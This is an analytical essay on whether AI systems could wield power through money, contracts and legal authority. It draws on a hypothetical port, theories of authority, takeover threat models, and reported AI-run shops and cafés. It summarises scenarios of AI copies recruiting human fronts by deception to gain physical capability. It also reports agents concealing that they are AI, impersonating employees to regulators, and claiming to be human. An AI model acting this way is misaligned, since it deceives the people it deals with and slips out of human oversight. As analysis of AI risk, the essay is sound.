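# Whether Control of Money, Contracts and Legal Authority Can Replace Physical Capability in AI-Run Institutions

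## The claim that money, contracts and legal authority are enough

An AI-run institution is a firm, agency or government in which AI systems make most of the spending, hiring and administrative decisions, whoever holds the formal titles. Software can send messages, but it needs people or machines to do physical work, and this is the basis of a common objection to the idea that AI could be dangerous. AI systems could use robots, or they could rely on the people who already do the work. Workers, suppliers and police officers act every day on wages, contracts and lawful orders from offices they never visit, and they might go on doing so if an AI system ran the office.

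Indirect command means getting physical things done by paying, contracting with or lawfully ordering other people, rather than doing them oneself. People at the top of large organisations exercise hardly any other kind of power. A transport minister, for example, has railways built without laying track. It is uncertain whether this arrangement depends on something about the officeholder, or the people around them, that would fail if a machine held the office.

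### An invented example: dredging a port

The owners of a hypothetical port have handed its daily administration to an AI system, though a human board of five still meets every three months. The system finds from depth soundings that silt has reduced the main channel's depth from 12 metres to 10.5. It orders the removal of 400,000 cubic metres of silt at 10 euros per cubic metre, a total of 4 million euros.

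The AI system sends a dredging company a purchase order in the port authority's name. A year ago the board passed a resolution that lets the system spend up to 5 million euros without a human signature. A purchasing officer could still hold the order back, and the board could withdraw the resolution. The dredging company wants to know whether the port will have to pay. The usual answer comes from the law of agency, which deals with those who act on behalf of others. A textbook chapter, *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, explains that the principal's liability depends on whether the agent had authority to make the contract, which may be express, implied or apparent. A principal may also become liable by ratifying a contract that the agent had no authority to make. The board's resolution would be express authority. If the port had paid the system's orders for years without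 complaint, a supplier could argue for apparent authority, and a board that knowingly paid for an unauthorised job might well have ratified it. Courts developed these rules for agents who are persons, which an AI system is not. The contracting party is therefore the port authority, which has legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

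The company's manager might turn the job down because the order book is full, or ask for a human signature before sending a ship. If the manager accepts, the AI system deals with the company under one kind of contract, and the company deals with its crew under another. *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents*, a paper on employment contracts and the theory of the firm, distinguishes market contracts from managerial control. Under a market contract the two sides agree on the actions and the payment, generally before they conclude the contract, whereas under managerial control workers do what a manager tells them in exchange for a wage. The port's contract with the company fixes a volume, a depth and a price, and the company's foreman tells the deckhands where to lower the suction pipe. The crew never takes an order from the AI system and need not know that it exists.

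Workers can still refuse. A captain can stay in harbour in bad weather, and a crew can strike or work slowly. A mechanic can walk off the ship for a better-paid job along the coast, which is the mechanic's outside option (what a worker would get by leaving or refusing).

After the ship leaves, someone must check whether the channel is 12 metres deep again. A surveyor can measure it with an echo sounder, but could also lie or take the contractor's word for it. The AI system could compare the survey with depth readings from passing ships, but if those are missing or don't match, it has to send another person.

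The company then sends its invoice, and the port's bank receives an instruction to pay. A compliance officer can hold the transfer and ask which human is behind it. If the transfer goes through, sellers of fuel and groceries must accept the money, or deckhands paid with it are unlikely to come back next season.

Courts and bailiffs get involved only when something goes wrong. Suppose the company took an advance of 1 million euros and never sent the ship, and the port sues. The judge might find for the port, or might hold that no valid contract existed because no human being had approved it. If the port wins, someone still has to enforce the judgment. A bailiff has to go to the company's yard and seize equipment, and calls the police if the company has locked the gate. Bailiffs and police are the last resort, using force when someone refuses to comply with an order, a contract or a judgment.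 Port administrators rarely need them, since most companies would rather pay than face them. But bailiffs and police officers can be slow, go on strike, or decide not to enforce a particular claim.

The order can also fail even when everyone in the chain is willing to work. Three of the five board members vote to remove the AI system and appoint a harbour master, who writes to the bank, the company and the crew and tells them to ignore the system's instructions. The system replies that the vote breached the port's statutes. Each recipient now has two sets of orders, both in the port's name, and a cautious bank will freeze the account until a court rules.

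### Five conditions

The port's order gets silt out of the water only if five conditions hold.

- Recognition: banks, courts and staff treat the AI system's decision as the institution's own.
- Payment: the money arrives, and it buys something the recipient wants.
- Performance: people do the work, and the institution can check that they did.
- Enforcement: someone acts when a supplier, worker or debtor refuses.
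- No rival claimant: nobody else gives orders in the institution's name and gets a hearing.

These failures are connected. A bank pays only on instructions it recognises, so an institution that loses recognition soon loses the ability to pay, and a rival claimant does damage mainly by putting recognition in doubt. The failures also take effect at different speeds. A frozen account stops new purchases the same afternoon, while a crew that trusts the port may work for some weeks on a promise of payment.

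A refusal also matters more at some points in the chain than at others. If ten dredging companies could do the job and each independently had an even chance of declining, all ten would decline about once in a thousand times. But the port has only one main bank, and only one court has jurisdiction over its contracts. If either one had an even chance of refusing, that alone would stop the job half the time. The assumption that the companies decide independently is also the one most likely to fail in a conflict, because they will all stop together if a court rules that the AI system's orders do not bind the port.

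### The weak claim and the strong claim

One could use the port to argue either for the weak claim that indirect command is enough while the surrounding human institutions work normally, or for the strong claim that it is enough indefinitely and against opposition.

The weak claim nearly describes how ports already run, except that a machine holds one of the positions of authority. It could still be false if enough people were unwilling to take instructions from software, or if the law did not treat a machine's decisions as the institution's own. These are factual questions, and a trial with a real business or agency, such as Andon Market, a shop where an AI manages human staff, can provide evidence on them.

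The strong claim requires all five conditions to hold while people who understand them are trying to break one, so no trial of that sort could establish it. A strike by the dredging crew would not test it either, because the port could hire another crew or go to court, relying on institutions that are working normally. The claim is tested when the opposition includes the bank, the court and the police. Running a port for a long time would not establish the claim, since an AI system might keep control for forty years because nobody objected and lose it within a week once somebody did.

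### Why people follow orders

Whether the conditions would still hold if an AI held the office depends on why people obey an office-holder at all. Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell telephone company, argued in 1938 that subordinates accept a message as authoritative only if they understand it, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to comply. People don't check every instruction this way, and Barnard held that each person has a "zone of indifference" within which they accept orders without question. The zone is wide for someone who finds that the job's benefits far outweigh its burdens, and very narrow for someone who barely thinks it worth staying.

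The economist Herbert Simon took from Barnard the idea that a person will follow a certain range of orders without weighing each one, and called this range the zone of acceptance. He turned the idea into a model in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). The model distinguishes a sales contract from an employment contract, and Simon used it to derive when the two sides would rationally prefer employment and what limits they would place on the employer's authority.

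Some invented figures illustrate the reasoning. Each day the port needs a labourer either to clean buoys or to mend fenders, with equal probability, and it learns which only in the morning. The right job is worth 300 euros to the port and the wrong one 50. The labourer would clean buoys for no less than 90 and mend fenders for no less than 110. If the port buys a fixed daily session of buoy cleaning for 130, it gets work worth 175 on average and gains 45. If it pays the same 130 as a wage and chooses the job each morning, it gains 170. Choosing late is therefore worth 125 a day to the port and leaves the labourer at most 20 worse off, so the two have good reason to agree on employment. The labourer would not do a third job, diving in contaminated water, for less than 400. No sensible person would let an employer assign that job for a wage of 130, so it stays outside the zone.

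This arithmetic does not depend on what kind of thing the employer is. If the labourer does not care who chooses between buoys and fenders, an AI system gets the same obedience for the same wage as a human manager would. A labourer who does care will want more money or will accept a shorter list of jobs. This supports the weak claim. The strong claim depends on people carrying out other kinds of orders, such as locking the board out of its own building or turning away a bailiff, and a dockworker's wage does not cover those.

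Barnard observed that people ascribe authority to messages from a superior position largely without regard to the ability of whoever holds it. In ordinary times, an AI system in the administrator's post would inherit some of that authority. Critics have objected, fairly, that Barnard's account of authority as granted from below leaves out how often bosses control and repress the people under them. Forced labour is the extreme case. But the overseers of forced labour are also subordinates, and somebody has to secure their obedience.

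A person can also issue orders that are obeyed to the letter and still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The power to sign, appoint or pay is formal authority. They argued that the structure of information determines who has real authority, and that who has formal authority in turn affects the information. They listed overload and urgency among the factors that shape a subordinate's real authority. Giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative, but the principal loses some control.

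The port's board is in this position. If the AI system issues 200 orders a week and the board has time to study only ten, the board signs the other 190 without judging them. Control can then pass to the system without anyone seizing it. The same reasoning applies to the system's own authority. If only the foreman knows where the silt lies and only the surveyor knows how deep the channel is, they hold real authority over the dredging, and the system is approving what they tell it. The board doesn't use its formal authority for most of the year, but that authority lets three members appoint a harbour master whom the bank will listen to.

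In the eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit to the few. He observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this to the harshest governments as well as the freest. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers who did the driving, the mamelukes or the praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion".

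Hume divided the opinion that supports government into a belief that the government is generally useful, a belief in its right to power, and a belief in rights of property. Self-interest, fear and affection add to these beliefs but cannot replace them. People expect rewards from a ruler only if they already believe that the ruler has authority or soon will. The prospect of reward can therefore strengthen an existing authority among particular people, but it cannot create authority over the public. An AI system with a large budget faces the same limit, because its promises of payment motivate people only if they recognize its authority. At the port, a bonus due in December would buy little loyalty from a crew that expected somebody to switch the administrator off in October. Fear also depends on existing beliefs, because a tyrant's own bodily strength reaches only a little way and any power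 beyond that depends on what others believe.

Hume also thought that property and power could stay in different hands for several ages. If a class owns a great deal but has no place in the constitution, the public will not favour its claims to rule. But if the class has even a small recognised share of power, it can extend that share until its power matches its property, as Hume believed the House of Commons had done in England. By that reasoning, an AI system with a fortune but no office would be less able to gain power than one with a modest office and a growing budget. Time might also help the system that held office. Hume held that people always come to see long-established power as rightful, so staff who had worked under an AI administrator for thirty years might come to regard it as the proper authority.

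Hume's premise that force lies with the governed, however, depends on soldiers being human. Much of the recent disagreement about AI and power is about what happens when machines replace human soldiers.

### Three positions on AI and human cooperation

Holden Karnofsky addressed the objection that AI systems lack bodies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He assumed AI systems that were no cleverer than people but could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that they wanted to overthrow humanity. His argument depends on how many copies could run at once. If training such a system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second, the computers that trained it could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. They could instead run several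 hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money by research and trading and use it to rent more computers.

To meet physical needs, the copies could operate equipment remotely or recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect. Karnofsky added in a footnote that an AI system might also sign agreements digitally and wire the funds itself, if people were willing to deal with it.

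This is concealed indirect command. People recognize the human front's authority, and no rival contests the AI systems' control because nobody knows about it. In the Cold Takes scenario, which Karnofsky called speculative, the AI systems use money and allies to set up a base where they can build robots and weapons, or to get into everyone else's computer systems. Hired and recruited people are therefore a route to physical capability, and Karnofsky did not argue that an AI system could do without that capability forever.

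Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which humans lose influence without any attack, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. They expect businesses to let AI systems decide on hiring, investment and suppliers, because a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to competitors that do not. On this account, the port's owners would have given up its administration for ordinary commercial reasons.

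Kulveit and colleagues argue that states depend on people to carry out their orders, which counts against the strong claim. Officials apply the law with discretion, and members of the security forces can question or refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. In their view, this dependence keeps states at least somewhat tied to human needs. If a government harms the population its soldiers come from too badly, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders without going that far. Automated surveillance and autonomous military units would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes.

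The need for human participation has often been a weak constraint. The same paper acknowledges that governments seized property and committed genocide while they depended on human beings at every level. It claims that human participation limits how far and how long a system can work against people, but that limit evidently still allows a great deal of harm.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups considers the risk of a small group using AI to take power. They argue that the need for human cooperation has limited such attempts, because would-be rulers have had to win over soldiers and officials who could refuse, and that automation removes this need. In their view, coup plotters would want AI systems to replace the people on whom indirect command relies.

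These three accounts disagree about who ends up in charge: a clique in Davidson's, the AI systems in Karnofsky's and possibly nobody in Kulveit's. But in all three, machines take over work that people could refuse to do. None defends the strong claim that money, contracts and legal authority are enough even when people still do the physical work, such as driving dredgers and serving writs. That claim is hard to defend because people who can enforce an order can also refuse to. Replacing them with machines removes that risk, but it relies on the physical capability that money and authority were supposed to make unnecessary.

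### What robots can do in late 2026

That replacement has begun in a few settings. Robot arms have welded and painted car bodies for decades, in enclosed cells where every part arrives in the same position. More recently, carmakers have tested humanoid robots that fetch and handle parts in factories laid out for people. Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars within mapped areas of several American cities. Keeping a dredger running through a winter, when pumps jam and cables wear, is much harder to automate than handling car parts or driving mapped streets. An AI administrator that needed its channel cleared this year would still have to hire a crew.

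## Andon Market, a shop where an AI manages human staff

An AI system has already hired a very small staff for a gift shop at 2102 Union Street in San Francisco. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents (language models connected to tools such as email and a bank card) in charge of real businesses to find out where they fail. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company took the premises on a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a shop there and run it profitably. Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. Andon Market opened in April 2026, selling books, candles, prints and games, and Luna managed it through security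 cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

Thirteen days in, Luna wrote in the Andon Market blog post *On Running a Real Business* that it had access to the bank account, purchasing, sales records and staff schedules. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. When a checkout tool broke, it reported the fault to "the Board", apparently the people at Andon Labs. A language model's account is poor evidence of its own independence, but later events fit the same pattern, in which Luna made the routine decisions and people stepped in when something went wrong.

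The budget and the card served the same purpose as the port board's resolution in the dredging example. A supplier has little reason to ask who or what placed an order if the card payment goes through.

### Hiring and supervising the staff

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reported that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes, and that it turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

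Some applicants may therefore have applied believing they would have a human boss. They knew otherwise once they started work, and at least some stayed. Fortune (2026) reported two full-time workers. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires (2026) worked part-time and was one of three people Luna had hired by August.

Luna scheduled staff badly from the start. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also once approved shifts on seven consecutive days, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised a report by The Decoder. California can require employers to pay extra for the seventh day, and Andon Labs would have been liable for any breach. Luna and a second agent, which runs an Andon Labs café in Stockholm, approved all 26 of their staff's leave requests.

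The employees' accounts suggest that Luna was easy to work for and easy to ignore. In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one clerk said he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, with an AI that has a checklist. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, however, unnamed employees found reporting to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". Both descriptions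 may be accurate, since people can dislike an easy job.

### The dismissal of August 2026

Six days before the hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of these late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The same employee bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the sales floor without permission.

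Accounts differ on how much Luna had done about the employee's lateness. The Next Web reported months of escalating warnings and extra training, whereas the business consultant Goryachev (2026) wrote in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that Luna let every late arrival go without a warning. The more detailed sequence in TechFeed makes an intermediate version likely, in which the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning, but Luna no longer took them into account.

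Andon Labs eventually intervened. One of its staff asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the rules and proposed another warning. When the staff member pointed out that there had already been warnings, Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal or, alternatively, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Pirate Wires reported that Luna had advised doing this in a conversation, which meant that a human had to do it.

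Perrigo (2026) reported the dismissal for TIME on 14 August in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. Andon Labs called it the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee, but said in a post quoted by Goryachev that it was "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

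In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna had a good deal of formal authority over the staff, and its access to the shift records should have given it real authority too. It used neither until someone at the lab raised the matter. The prompts were also leading, since any manager whose employer asks twice whether a certain worker should stay can guess the expected answer. The employee lost the job on Luna's recommendation, but Andon Labs decided when Luna would consider the question and had the final say.

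### Seven models on the same case

Andon Labs checked whether other models would also have recommended dismissal. It replayed the case three times on each of seven models, and TechFeed reported that four of them recommended dismissal every time. The more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs gave no reason why. After a user of the social network X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, the lab tested that model, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

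Three runs per model is a small sample. If seven models chose at random with even odds, each would have a one-in-eight chance of recommending dismissal all three times, so about one would be expected to do so, and four is clearly more than that. GPT-5.6 Terra's three refusals are weaker evidence, because a single model choosing at random would also have a one-in-eight chance of refusing every time. Even so, the variation between models makes it less likely that the facts of the case or the lab's prompts determined the answer. An owner who wants a stricter or more lenient manager may be able to get one by changing the model.

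The models agreed far more about hiring a replacement. In all 21 replays, they recommended hiring the applicant despite frequent job changes and other warning signs. When Andon Labs reminded them what the dismissed employee had done, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then made one confirmed reference a condition of employment, and the applicant did not get the job.

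### What Luna could not do

Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the shop's staff. It guarantees their pay, and employment law protects them like any other employees. In its launch post, which Fortune quoted, the company wrote that no one's livelihood there depended solely on an AI's decisions, and added "For now." Luna told Sherwood News that it drew no salary and that Andon Labs Inc. fully owned Andon Market. An unpaid landlord or worker would have a claim against the company, which has legal personhood.

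The shop also could not sell anything when Luna was offline. Customers normally pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy. The Next Web reported that in June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. Over about two weeks of emails, Luna sent the visitors failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs eventually arrived broken.

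The employee was standing next to the mugs and could have handed them over, but the sale didn't happen. This shows staff keeping to a limit on their authority even with the manager absent, which is the kind of obedience that indirect command requires. It also shows that the arrangement is fragile. Most shops let the clerk work the till, but an institution where only one agent can approve transactions can't trade when that agent is unavailable.

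### Sales, losses and mistakes

Andon Market has made sales but no profit. In April Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews. Some of the $38,800 difference presumably went to unsold stock, so the trading loss may be smaller. Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and lack of business intuition.

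Several of the mistakes involved goods and people that Luna could not see. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 out on the shop floor. It picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. It could not reproduce its own logo, a moon face, so the version on the mural differed from those on the merchandise. These errors cost little, but they matter here because suppliers filled a foolish order as readily as a sensible one. The payment was valid, and nobody outside the shop had any reason to ask what it was for.

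### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The company again signed the lease itself. Mona read the lease and listed tasks that included registering as a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit by its deadline, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected applicants without enough experience of speciality coffee, and hired two baristas, whom it managed over Slack at all hours. One of them thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, but he got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, he said the pay was good but expressed reservations about his right to disconnect from work.

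Mona could make deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. When Daily Sabah published *Meet Mona* (2026), sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget was left.

Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to buy from a grocery delivery service at higher prices. One of these deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe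 in Stockholm*, the baristas then set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf in full view of the customers for the strangest things Mona had bought.

The baristas therefore accepted an unreasonable demand on their time, openly mocked their manager, and corrected its factual errors. All of this happens in ordinary cafés, but it would be unusual for a manager to impersonate two employees in emails to city regulators, as Mona did. An official who receives such an email believes that a particular person wrote it and will answer for it. Mona got its message through by using the names of employees whom the city recognised.

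### How people talked earlier agents out of their money

Andon Labs tested agents on vending machines before the shop and the café. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and they could pay Andon Labs a fee to refill a machine, which is indirect command on a very small scale. Customers could send the agents requests over Slack and often benefited when an agent made a bad deal.

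The best-known trial was Project Vend, which the company ran with Anthropic in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper was a modified version of Claude called Claudius. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It also said employees goaded Claudius into selling goods far below cost, particularly tungsten cubes, which are small, heavy novelties. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described how a customer posing as a "legal influencer" got discounts and free cubes from Claudius.

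For the second phase, in late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, a customer database, better inventory tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. They also extended the business to New York and London. Revenue rose and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The Next Web noted that Anthropic still found a worrying naivety about contracts, security threats and impostors. In December 2025, *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent running a machine in their office into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

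Fraudsters also deceive human purchasing officers, but a person who has given away the stock once will usually be more careful the next day, and will know what the chief executive looks like. An agent that judges people by what they type has less to go on, and its customers could try one story after another with little effort. Control of a budget is therefore worth less to an AI system than the amount in the account, because persuasive people can get some of the money.

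Impostors also threaten the fifth condition, the absence of a rival claimant. Unlike the port's board members, an impostor who convinces the agent by message that they are its boss needs no vote. The bank and the suppliers will then carry out the agent's orders because they come from the usual account. In the second phase, better tools reduced the losses from ordinary trading but did not fix this weakness. Claude models have improved since then, and the published accounts of Andon Market do not describe a comparable swindle. That may just be because a shop that sells candles to passers-by attracts fewer people who enjoy testing the manager.

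### Whose orders the staff followed

The employees at Andon Market may have obeyed Luna, the AI manager, because it controlled their shifts and their jobs. Luna had hired them and wrote the rota, and one of them eventually lost their job on its recommendation. If that explains their behaviour, an AI system needs only a manager's ordinary powers to direct people.

But Luna hardly used those powers. It granted every request for leave and tolerated one employee's lateness for months. A clerk could ignore its instructions without consequences. Staff who saw this had little reason to fear for their shifts, or for their wages, which Andon Labs guaranteed. The threat of dismissal became real only when the lab took an interest, so fear of Luna cannot explain why people kept turning up before then.

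The staff may instead have been obeying Andon Labs, which employed them, paid them and could overrule Luna at any time. Petersson said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. The staff also knew they were taking part in a publicised experiment. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the startup. If he is right, part of the employees' job was to let an AI manage them, and by following its instructions they were doing what their human employer wanted.

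This explains the wages and the firing better, but staff with a guaranteed wage still need to be told what to do. Luna gave most of those instructions, from which deliveries to expect to the awkward rule about the telephone. Simon's model of employment fits both facts. Andon Labs' money bought a zone of acceptance, a range of orders the staff would follow, and Luna chose the tasks within it. The manager of a chain store is in much the same position, because the chain employs the staff and its head office can tell them to stop following the manager's orders. The clerk who stayed on the sales floor when Luna wanted him in the back was deciding for himself where the zone ended.

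The case therefore gives the weak claim modest support. People will take routine instructions from software if a recognised company backs it, and suppliers will take its money. Luna had recognition and could make payments because Andon Labs provided both its standing and its funds. Performance was patchy. The staff did the work, but Luna overlooked lateness in its own records and repeatedly reported an electrical cover as litter. Enforcement against the late employee worked, but people at the lab had to start it, and they also finished it.

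No one contested Luna's authority over the staff, but only because Luna deferred to Andon Labs, the one organisation that could have done so. A conflict between them would be a more informative test, for example if Andon Labs told the clerks to close at four and Luna told them to stay until seven, or if the lab stopped paying wages and left Luna to pay them from the shop's account. The published reports describe no such conflict, and the lab could end one by cancelling Luna's payment card.

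More businesses may soon run this way. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of the platform behind its own shops. It lets other people hand a company over to agents that have email, a phone, banking and a web browser. Slashdot described it as a research preview with a waiting list. The lab wants Pion to enable many more experiments than it could run itself. In each one, the owner who signs up will be able to take the business back, as Andon Labs can in San Francisco.

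## Software that hires by the task, from RentAHuman to delivery platforms

Luna managed staff for a company that employed them and guaranteed their pay. An AI agent can also pay strangers for single tasks and never deal with them again. The founders of RentAHuman opened the website for this purpose in February 2026. Ride-hailing and delivery companies have bought physical work by the task for over a decade, on a far larger scale, using software that offers jobs, sets prices and blocks workers who don't meet the required standard. Of the five conditions, payment and performance matter most here.

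### How RentAHuman works

Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February after a day and a half of AI-assisted programming, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People create profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. AI agents access them through a programming interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

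*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes the hiring process. The agent searches for workers by skill, place and price. It can book a worker directly or post a "bounty", a public advertisement to which people apply. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker has done the task and submitted proof, often a photo or a written confirmation. The Decoder reported that workers are paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency.

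An account named Clawdia, connected through MCP, requested hand delivery of a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS position attached. An automated system posted seven tasks telling workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where software would collect them.

These requesters needed hardly any recognition, because the money was already in escrow. Workers would also have struggled to tell whether a requester was a company, a person or a program. The site labelled the requester "human" in its data for 300 of the 303 listings Mehta and Deshkumar collected, including all 99 that came through the API or MCP.

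### Registered people and paid tasks

Around 130 people signed up for RentAHuman on the first night, and the total was approaching 600,000 when Built In wrote about the site. By December 2026, the site's *Hire humans for any task* page advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

There were far fewer tasks, with the site's public interface returning a total of 303 listings on 20 February. The homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, which is exactly the number of places for workers in those 303 listings. A single listing could have 500 places for people to follow a social media account. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of them had not filled any places. A requester can close a listing by hand, so "completed" doesn't mean that anyone did the work or got paid.

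YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked again on 31 May and found 779 listings that asked for a task, 404 of which requesters had already cancelled. Neither study could observe payments in general, so the number of people who have earned money through the site remains unknown. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claimed 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. This revenue, four cents per user per month, is the site's income rather than the workers'.

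Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a journalist's attempt to earn money on the site, which brought in nothing. One of the two security researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters get the action they want at the application stage, before they owe anything. Even if every requester were honest, most workers would earn nothing, because the site has hundreds of thousands of workers and only a few hundred listings.

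Some people did get work. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) described a listing in Porto that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. The listing gave no reason, and someone did the task. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours.

### Who posts the tasks

The sign in Budapest read "An AI hired me for this job", but the offer came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist trying out the site for a project. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

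The two studies support him. In February, 204 of the 303 listings (67 per cent) came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. In May, the site's data attributed 676 of the 779 tasks to humans, 72 to agents or bots and 31 to "other". Neither the channel nor the label shows whether an AI system acted on its own initiative, because a person can use an API key and a bot can operate a browser. One MCP account, which sometimes called itself Claude, posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which hints at automation. The 72 tasks in May came from only 20 display names, so a handful of experimenters may account for most of the agents' demand.

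Nobody has counted how many of the tasks are publicity stunts. The Decoder described an early offer from an AI called Symbient, which would pay $100 for holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it. By October, marketing campaigns were among the most common assignments, and the first example of a task on the site's homepage is now putting a sign on a busy corner.

### Ratings, pay and deactivation

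About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). On a typical ride-hailing app, the software offers a driver a trip at a stated price, the driver accepts or declines, and the passenger rates the driver afterwards. The ratings affect whether the driver can go on working, so nobody has to order the driver to be polite or punctual.

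In research across a dozen countries, platform drivers told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing.

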